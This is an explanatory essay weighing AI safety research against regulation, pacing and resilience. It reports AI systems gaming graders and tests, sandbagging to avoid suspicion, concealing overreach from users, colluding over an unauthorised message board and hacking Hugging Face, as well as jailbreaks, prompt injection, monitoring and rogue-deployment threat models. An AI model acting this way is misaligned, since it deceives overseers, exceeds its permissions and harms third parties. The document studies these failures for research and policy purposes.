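# Why AI safety research is given priority as the response to dangerous AI failures

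## What is AI safety research, and what else can be done about dangerous AI?

AI safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Researchers look for training methods that bring a system's behaviour closer to what its developers want, study what happens inside trained systems, test them for dangerous abilities, and build defences against people who try to misuse them. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), do both. Both kinds of research need compute, the expensive chips and data-centre time used to train, study and run models.

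Many researchers, funders and labs think paying for safety research is the most important response to AI systems that could fail catastrophically. Others would put laws, slower AI development or stronger defences first.

AI safety research differs from capabilities research in its purpose. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which thousands of people signed, called for research "not only on making AI more capable" but also on making it robust and beneficial. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, limits its subject to work on making AI trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". A weakness of defining safety research by its purpose is that research done for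 safety can have other effects. Methods that let people supervise a system smarter than themselves also make it more practical to build one. Bengio and colleagues also warn against "safetywashing", which means using safety to justify work that brings no net gain in safety.

### The main kinds of safety research

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers can rarely write those goals down, so they train the system to score well on a measurable stand-in. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary office-cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess. It could earn the reward by switching off its cameras or covering the mess. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it has since happened in real systems. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI system that found flaws in how its programming work was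 scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced code that passed the tests without solving the problems. They add that nobody yet knows what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. Most alignment research therefore studies behaviour, and good behaviour in the cases researchers have checked is only limited evidence of good behaviour in other cases.

Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally, rather than what it outputs. One example is a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags patterns that resemble harmful behavior. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for safety research, the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited researchers to test how useful such probes are. Some labs now use interpretability to supplement their alignment tests, but according to Bengio and colleagues, it remains unclear whether the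 newer techniques work better than simpler ones.

Testing and evaluation is the attempt to measure what a model can do and what it tends to do. In an uplift study, for instance, researchers compare how well people with and without access to a model manage a task such as planning a biological attack. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests missed a strong tendency to flatter in GPT-4o, which went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. A newer problem is that models can often detect when someone is testing them. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, noticed this so often in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

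A robust system keeps behaving as intended when it receives unfamiliar inputs or inputs designed to break it. The standard example of such an attack is the "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. Entrants in one large competition found more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. Developers respond mainly by training models against known attacks, which Bengio and colleagues call a standard but flawed defence. This training has made attacks much more laborious but has not stopped them.

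Security research aims to protect AI systems from theft, tampering and hijacking. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) may follow them when it reads the page. Researchers are working on agents that ignore such instructions and on ways to confine agents so that a hijacked one can do little damage. Tampering is a particular worry with open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. One team removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. When they later tried to teach the model this material, it resisted more than ten times as well as models whose safeguards were added after training.

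These labels overlap, and people divide the field differently. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, including "control" research, which studies whether monitoring and restrictions would hold even if alignment had failed and several AI systems were working together to evade them. Some writers also count policy research. Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an early interview with Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides safety work into a technical half and a "strategic" half, which includes the politics of AI development and the prevention of arms races. Estimates of the field's funding depend on which work is counted. Below, "safety research" means the technical half.

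### The other responses

Governments can pass laws that require labs to test their models and report accidents, or that make labs liable for the harm their products cause. People can support such laws without doubting the value of safety research. Bengio and colleagues, whose purpose is to attract money to that research, write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

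Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, by rule or by agreement. A pause is the extreme case, in which growth stops for a time. Either would give the other responses more time to work.

Resilience is society's ability to withstand harmful AI once it exists, through measures such as patched software and defences against pandemics. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) presents it as an overlooked option that is "highly tractable", whereas slowing AI is politically contentious and alignment is technically uncertain. One measure it proposes is preparing for the damage that containment itself would cause, for example if a government had to shut down critical infrastructure to contain a runaway system. The claim of tractability is more asserted than measured, but interest in resilience has certainly grown. The Singapore agenda of 2026 gives resilience its own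 section for the first time, on the grounds that a year of growing misuse and malfunction had shown prevention to be insufficient. Some resilience work is therefore research too, but it counts here as a separate response because most of it changes hospitals, software and power grids rather than the AI systems themselves.

Finally, people can decide not to build certain systems. A lab can do this on its own, or a state can impose it. The Statement on Superintelligence (2025), which the Future of Life Institute hosts and more than 134,000 people have signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at any cognitive work. The ban would last until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely. That consensus seems hard to reach without a good deal of safety research, so even the most restrictive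 response depends on the research to some extent. Laws that require safety tests also depend on it, because they can work no better than the tests themselves.

### More, first, or faster than capabilities?

Someone who calls safety research a priority may mean any of these:

1. Safety research should get more than it gets now.
2. Safety research should come first among the responses to dangerous AI.
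3. Safety research should grow relative to capability research.

People often conflate these, but they are independent. For example, a hypothetical world might spend $1 billion a year on safety research and $100 billion on capability research.

Suppose another billion dollars for safety research would do a lot of good, but another billion for resilience would do even more. Suppose also that the benefits of AI to medicine and science justify tripling capability research from $100 billion to $300 billion. The best plan might then double safety research from $1 billion to $2 billion, even though it isn't the top priority and its funding would fall from 1/100 of capability spending to 1/150.

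Safety research could be the best use of money among the responses to dangerous AI and still not merit a larger budget. This would be true if a dollar spent on it did more good than a dollar spent on laws, pacing or resilience, but less than a dollar spent on malaria nets, and if the balance between safety and capability research were already about right.

Governments could agree on a slowdown that halves spending on capability research to $50 billion, while spending on safety research stays at $1 billion because the field already has all the money it can use. Pacing would then double the ratio of safety to capability spending, as the third claim requires, without any increase in safety funding.

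AI safety research can be the top priority without being short of money this year. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but most of that money is held up because very few advisers can find and vet projects. If so, an additional donation may achieve little for now.

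The 2015 letter called for more research but did not compare it with regulation or a slowdown. Bengio and colleagues observe that investment in capabilities keeps outpacing safety efforts and conclude that safety research needs to grow faster. They support the first claim and lean towards the third, but their insistence on incentives and accountability is hard to reconcile with the second. The second claim is the hardest to establish because it requires evidence about the alternatives as well as evidence that safety research works.

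### How funders compare uses of money

Many funders in this area rank problems by three questions: how large the problem is, how neglected it is, and how far more resources would go towards solving it (its tractability, or solvability). Coefficient Giving devised the test, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that advises people on careers, gives a quantified version. The quantity of interest is the good that one more dollar does, which splits into three factors:

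$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The first factor is scale, the second is solvability, and the third is neglectedness. The intermediate terms cancel, so the product equals the quantity on the left.

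Neglectedness matters because people take the best opportunities first, so extra money achieves less in a field that already has more. Say a field spends $100 million a year, and doubling that would solve 1% of its problem. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase, so it would solve roughly 0.01% of the problem. If the field already spent $1 billion, and doubling would still solve 1%, the same million would be a 0.1% increase and would solve a tenth as much. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources produces about the same progress. Because neglectedness and the other factors vary so widely, it scores each on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times the value, and adds the scores.

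The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are unreliable. Solvability is usually the hardest to score because it is a forecast, and for problems that need new inventions it depends on expert judgement. The result also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. Malaria will look better than global health because it is one of the more promising parts of global health, and a well-chosen part of safety research will likewise look better than the whole. Much useful work may also come from people with other motives, such as a lab that fixes jailbreaks to keep its customers. 80,000 Hours usually leave this indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and allow for it under solvability, where it is easy to forget. Neglect is also a good sign only if others have stayed away for bad reasons. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the 80,000 Hours framework, objects that it gives this factor too much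 weight with little justification, and that even a shallow look at a problem would be better evidence. That seems right where such a look is possible, though it may not reveal much either about research whose results are years away.

The test suits the first of the three claims best, where it compares dangerous AI with other problems such as malaria or factory farming. When it compares responses to dangerous AI, the scale of the problem is the same for each, so the ranking depends on how many resources each response already gets and what doubling them would achieve. Even then, counting only donors' dollars can mislead, because a campaign to pause AI development may cost a donor little and the rest of the economy a great deal. For the third claim, the formula has no term for the possibility that capability research makes the problem worse.

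### How the priority arose

By January 2015 more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, including Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking and all three founders of DeepMind, had signed the open letter on research priorities, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The number of signatories later passed 11,000. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed five problems that researchers could study on ordinary machine-learning systems, and avoided discussing superintelligence because they considered it needlessly speculative. For some years after that, the question was how to allocate what the Future of Life Institute called "limited funding and too few researchers". If powerful AI was five years away, they were needed for the most urgent work, but if it was thirty years away, they could also go to theory. By early 2025 Open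 Philanthropy was offering about $40 million in a single five-month funding call, and its stated reasons included superintelligence. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its two main reasons for moving quickly are that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner and that a wave of new donations may be coming. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

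Growth on this scale weakens part of the original case by the funders' own test. If the whole field had grown as fast as that one budget, an extra dollar would now do about a sixth of the good it did in 2024, unless the work has become easier to do well. Coefficient Giving reports that it still finds many projects worth funding and is limited mainly by staff time.

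## Which failures is safety research meant to prevent?

Safety researchers work on at least six failure modes, or distinct ways an AI system can go wrong: reward hacking, goals that generalise wrongly, deception, loss of control, misuse by people, and failures that arise only when many AI agents interact. These overlap, and one incident in July 2026 involved most of them.

### Reward hacking

Developers train current agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the grader checks only part of what the developers want. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how this happens in programming. Developers take a public software project as it stood before its programmers fixed some bug, give the model a description of the bug, and run hidden tests on the result. A model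 that repairs the bug passes, but so may one that deletes the tests, writes code that recognises the test inputs, or finds a copy of the fix that the programmers later wrote. Both get the same score, so training strengthens the cheat just as it would an honest repair. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, developers in effect train models to be "very aggressive about convincing us that they've solved the problem".

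METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. METR usually summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Reward hacking therefore makes tests of a model's ability unreliable, as well as spoiling the work itself. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

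AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the word "cheating" without implying any intent to deceive. It is still concerned that cheating could mislead users when success is hard to verify, and that more capable models may find cheats nobody foresaw.

Much of the research on reward hacking is about measuring it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) provides 89 coding environments, each with a planted opportunity to cheat, so that software can detect the cheating automatically. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four small open models train on programming problems with a lenient grader that they can fool, while a strict grader checks their answers without affecting the reward. The difference between the two pass rates shows how much of the apparent progress is cheating. Other researchers try to prevent reward hacking by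 first training a model to hold certain rules or values. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that this did not stop a small OpenAI model from learning to cheat.

### Goals that generalise wrongly

An AI can learn the wrong goal even when its grader makes no mistakes. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. Getting the coin and running to the right earned the same score in training, and the agent learned to run to the right. The two goals lead to different behavior only when the coin is somewhere else.

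A language model may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, rather than what its developers want. Researchers call such a model a reward-seeker. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that does what its developers want. Adding more varied training examples may not help, because a competent reward-seeker will score well on those too.

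Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, devised a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed to match. To instil a belief, they trained the model further on thousands of generated fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treat a claim about the grader as fact. They didn't put the claim in a prompt because the model might disbelieve it or suspect a test. The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the details.

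In a typical case, the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model trains on documents that claim the reverse. The documents never show an AI system acting on these preferences, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The opposing party is necessary because of a problem that turned up in early trials. When the documents gave only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it, and a model that switched to comprehensions might have been trying to please its users. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

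$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers } f - \text{rate of } f \text{ when the other party prefers } f$$

Here *f* is a feature such as list comprehensions, which one party prefers and the other prefers the opposite of. A gap of 100 percentage points would mean that the model always follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap would mean that it follows the other party's.

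To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it was slightly wrong for the version trained to please users, which seemed to favour the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. The error still suggests that the method is more reliable for measuring changes in a model than absolute levels. The team also tested models that Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, it rose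 only from 2 to 15.

The main experiment used four checkpoints, copies saved at successive stages, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents.

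The team then replaced coding style with honesty. In one condition the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, and in the other they described the reverse. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish the task. It broke the promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
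|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at a rate close to the 87% before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. It largely stopped once it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

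A model like this could do well on an honesty test because it expects honesty to score well, and its developers would learn little from the result about what it does when nobody is grading. The evidence is limited, however. It comes from a single training run and mostly from short, simple programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and less consistent on two of the four main sets of tasks. The checkpoints also had none of the safety training that labs give to released models. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several related goals such a model might be pursuing, and that the risks differ between them.

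Research on this failure includes audits like those Højmark and colleagues recommend, with checks throughout training rather than only after release. Inoculation prompting instead changes the instructions during training to bring them closer to what the grader rewards. Exploiting the grader then involves less disobedience, so the model is less likely to learn that disobedience is rewarded. The method helps in part but can still produce unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

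### Deception

If a grader penalises the misbehaviour it can see, training rewards a model for hiding misbehaviour as well as for behaving better. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos Preview model. The model obtained answers it had no permission to see, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

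METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the largest collection of such cases here. It lists 44 in which an agent knowingly went against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and did something to conceal it. In five, the concealment could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the record, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the list is stronger evidence than most laboratory demonstrations. It doesn't show how often agents deceive people, because METR picked 18 of the cases from its own evaluations for being interesting, and 21 come from documents that Anthropic chose to publish. Labs that look harder and publish more will also appear in the list more often.

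Researchers also build simulations to see what agents might do when the stakes are higher. Anthropic describes four in which AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, and coached people to disclose confidential information. These incidents happened only in experiments, and Anthropic considers them early warning signs.

The main defence is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This works only as long as the model writes candidly, so METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to penalise models for what they write there. A model punished in training for admitting that it cheated might simply stop admitting it. Interpretability could cover some of what monitoring misses. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, an internal detector found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about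 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It could begin inside a lab, where agents already write code and run experiments. An agent would have to get computing power without permission, start other agents on it, and keep them running after people noticed. Training that rewards finishing a task by any available means could be enough to cause this, even without hostility to humans, because extra computing power helps with most tasks.

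METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most direct attempt to judge how close this is. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against efforts to shut it down. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

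That is an expert judgement, and METR did not observe a rogue deployment. The process also depended on the companies' goodwill, since each could withdraw without anyone knowing. METR admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. Its conclusion is still better evidence than a lab's assessment of itself.

Control researchers try to make sure people could still shut such agents down. OpenAI wants its monitoring to eventually shut them down in severe cases without waiting for a person.

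### Misuse by people

Misuse could cause a catastrophe even if the AI system never pursues a goal of its own and does just what its user asks. For example, a model could supply the skill someone lacks to break into a company's network or make a pathogen. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but a harmful request can look legitimate, because a security engineer fixing a flaw needs much of the same information as a criminal exploiting it. A determined user may also get around the refusals by finding a jailbreak or retraining an open-weight model.

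OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and has added corresponding safeguards. This is evidence about what the models might help someone do, but it does not show how many people have tried or how much harm they would have done without AI.

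The research is mostly the jailbreak work, training data filtering and uplift studies described earlier. It can make a particular model harder to misuse, but it offers little protection once someone else releases an equally capable model without safeguards.

### Failures among many agents

Agents that behave acceptably alone can still fail as a group. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), following a 2025 classification by Hammond and colleagues, names three forms of group failure: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Because each agent's output becomes another agent's input, one compromised agent can pass harmful behaviour to the rest, and a false claim can seem more credible as agents repeat it. Collusion can also arise by accident when developers specify the rewards badly. Anthropic finds that agents work together efficiently when their inputs and outputs are clear,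 but struggle when they interact as peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

Until July 2026, much of this concern was based on theory or small experiments. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several models with reduced safeguards could attack software. The model most involved in the incident was an internal one, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat, and on July 8 one of them set up a message board that other agents could read.

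Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist later spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board over five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had a general way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They expected the automatic scorer to reject these answers, so they divided up the work of finding out how it operated and how to fool it. That work led to the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues about the scorer. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% joined in quickly.

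The scorer did not make the check that they were worried about, so the whole attack could not have improved their results.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. In a shorter summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. When they tampered with their own records, they were trying to fool the scorer.

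The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know of the board or understand its significance.

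Several failure modes occurred together here. The agents were hacking a reward. OpenAI also thinks the unauthorised communication began as a goal that generalised wrongly, because it had trained agents to cooperate on some tasks and they also cooperated on tasks they should have done alone. Both this communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Working as a group increased the scale of the failures, since each agent could start from what the others had found.

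Dario Amodei, who worked on the 2016 list of safety problems and now runs Anthropic, describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledges that nobody was hurt in July and that the economic damage was minimal. His description fits the agents that risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest, but it fits less well the agents that refused or got in each other's way. His forecast depends mainly on capabilities continuing to grow faster than alignment improves. He also reports that similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so it would be a mistake to blame one company's carelessness.

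Carelessness did contribute, since OpenAI ran these tests without the protections it uses for its public products. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but the outside investigators did not examine the safeguards. If OpenAI is right, existing tools could have prevented the worst of the incident, but they would not have changed what the agents were inclined to do. To change those inclinations, OpenAI is working on training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken or impossible, teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and keeps them within their permissions over long tasks.

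### Why misalignment gets most of the attention

Reward hacking, wrongly generalised goals and deception are all forms of misalignment, and people fear that they could lead to loss of control. They attract so much attention partly because the damage may be permanent. A company can withdraw a faulty product, but if people can no longer stop an AI system, they can't correct the mistake. The same argument applies to misuse, since someone could use an obedient model to engineer a pandemic, which would also be irreversible.

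A more distinctive problem is that misalignment is hard to see in tests. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to evade detection. Better test results could therefore mean that the problem was solved or that it was hidden, and developers would need evidence from inside the model or from its training to tell the difference.

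Reward-seeking also has no agreed solution, unlike a security flaw, which engineers usually know how to repair. The usual response is to train against the bad behaviour, but that may only teach the model more about what graders want. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as labs do more reinforcement learning and models become more aware of their situation.

These reasons justify a great deal of research on misalignment, but they don't show that misalignment is the most likely source of harm this year. In June 2026, METR thought the risk of a catastrophic loss of control was low more because AI systems had limited capabilities than because they were well aligned.

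### What technical research hardly touches

Some serious harms would remain even if all this research succeeded. An AI system that reliably does a job as its owner wishes can still put people out of work. Reliability may even speed this up, because employers hesitate to hand work to a system that cheats. Amodei lists serious economic disruption as a separate risk, alongside loss of control and misuse. The remedies are mostly in tax, welfare and employment policy.

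Safety research can also only partly prevent concentration of power. A government or company with very capable and obedient AI could do without many of the people whose cooperation it now needs, including those who might refuse an order. Security research can make it harder to steal a model, and testing might reveal that someone has secretly trained a model to favour them. But neither can determine who should control the model, which is a question for constitutions, competition law and elections.

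For the six failure modes that research does address, other responses could help as well:

| Failure mode | Research that targets it | Other response that could also reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Graders that check how a model did a task; test environments with planted opportunities to cheat | Liability for developers whose systems report false success |
| Goals that generalise wrongly | Audits of checkpoints during training; interpretability | Pacing, so that developers have time to investigate before training further |
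| Deception | Monitoring of chains of thought; detectors that read internal activity | Laws that require outside evaluation and incident reports |
| Loss of control | Control research; secure isolation of agents | Pacing; a decision not to build certain systems; plans for emergency shutdown |
| Misuse by people | Resistance to jailbreaks; filtering of training data; uplift studies | Resilience, such as patched software and pandemic defences; criminal law |
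| Failures among many agents | Training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions; tests of whole groups | Limits on deploying large groups of agents; shared reporting of incidents between companies |

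## Why put safety research ahead of other responses?

Every failure mode in the table above has at least one remedy besides research. People who would still fund research before anything else rarely write out their whole argument, but it comes down to six premises:

1. Some AI failures would be irreversible, so learning from them afterwards is not enough.
2. Nobody knows a method that reliably prevents these failures in systems much more capable than today's.
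3. Such methods take years to develop, so the work must start early.
4. Markets underfund the work, because a lab bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit.
5. Research can start without an agreement between rivals.
6. Laws and slowdowns achieve little unless someone finds out what safe development requires.

Premises 1 to 4 support doing more safety research, but they support other responses just as well. If nobody knows how to prevent an irreversible failure, that is also a reason not to build the system. Pandemic defences take years to prepare and are underfunded by markets too. Only premises 5 and 6 set research apart from the alternatives, so the claim that research should come first depends on them.

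### 1. Some failures would be irreversible

OpenAI could learn from its agents' attack on Hugging Face because people could still stop the agents, but after a permanent loss of control nobody would get a second attempt.

One objection is that if developers had an early, weak version of a dangerous system, they could find its faults, reset it and try again as often as they liked. This works only if the weak version shows the faults that the strong one will have. A model that can predict that bad behaviour will lead to retraining may behave well until retraining is no longer possible. A reset also doesn't affect copies running elsewhere.

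The time to respond could also run out. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that some leading AI researchers think the world is unprepared for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. This is a warning, not evidence that such an explosion will happen. But the premise is only that some failures would be irreversible, which is easy to accept. Their likelihood matters more for deciding how much to spend.

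### 2. No known method is reliable

Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that these work in the long term. Researchers interviewed by Huo (2026) in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* think safety is falling behind as the companies race to build more capable and autonomous systems.

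Nobody can yet test systems much more capable than today's, so there is no direct evidence on whether current methods would work for them. They might work, but the premise that nobody can show this in advance seems right.

The difficulty of making AI safe could also count against research. If no method can work, then money spent looking for one is wasted, and the only safe course is not to build the systems. The case for research therefore depends on the problem being too hard for ordinary product development but not too hard for a larger research effort. Even funders who believe this may not know which research to fund. *Expert Survey* (2025), in which specialists rated 105 areas of technical research for importance and tractability, describes considerable uncertainty about which would reduce risk most for a given effort.

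### 3. Methods take years to develop

Some research has to happen in sequence because one result determines what to try next. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, an essay by campaigners for more funding, illustrates this with Warren Buffett's remark that nine pregnant women can't produce a baby in a month. Training people also takes time, and the *Expert Survey* found a shortage of researchers with the necessary skills. If a government waited for an emergency, it could find the money within a week but would still lack trained researchers.

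The main objection is that early work may address the wrong problem. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Owen Cotton-Barratt called this "nearsightedness". In the article's example, researchers spend years making deep neural networks safe and transparent, but powerful AI ends up using a completely different design. So far, the most capable systems are still neural networks. Coding agents also now behave much like the imaginary cleaning robot of 2016, which covered up the mess to earn its reward. But foreseeing reward hacking did not prevent it, so early work can identify the right problem and still be far from solving it.

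There is also a case for saving some of the money, because researchers can learn more about dangerous systems once they have more capable models to study. The funding essay accepts that alignment work may be most productive near the end, but argues that spending now trains people who will be available then and makes large safety budgets seem normal. This is a good argument for building up the field early, but a weaker one for spending most of the money early.

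According to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Such automation might leave much less time for safety work. It might also provide a great many automated safety researchers, though people would need a way to check their results.

### 4. Markets underfund the work

Much safety research is a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily keep others from benefiting. Suppose a lab could spend $100 million on a method that prevents $1 billion of expected harm, of which only $50 million would fall on the lab. The lab would lose $50 million by developing the method, although the world would gain $900 million. If rivals could copy the method for free, each lab would also have a reason to free-ride by waiting for another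 to pay.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) concludes that AI safety "may be underfunded by default", and proposes an international Safety Project to which countries would contribute jointly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects the incentive to invest to be weakest when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that a lab must pay the fixed costs of research up front, while much of the benefit goes to others. This is the standard argument for public research grants, and it applies better to basic research than to small improvements in a lab's own product.

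The argument is weaker where customers can tell which products are safer. A business that catches a coding agent faking its tests may switch to another supplier. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which applies the free-rider argument to training data that makes models safer, acknowledges that the argument depends on how safety affects consumer behavior. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), companies have an incentive to underinvest in safety if buyers can't find out how likely or damaging a failure is. Failures can also hurt people who never bought the product, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car.

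Buyers seem to care about some kinds of AI safety. Bengio and colleagues cite business polls and research in which safety and risk have become a leading obstacle to adopting AI, especially agents. Labs therefore have a commercial reason to work on reward hacking in everyday programming and on agents that criminals can hijack. They have much less reason to pay for preventing a loss of control that would harm everyone, since no court could make a company pay for damage far greater than everything it owns. Donors who accept the public-good argument should favour work that no customer would pay for.

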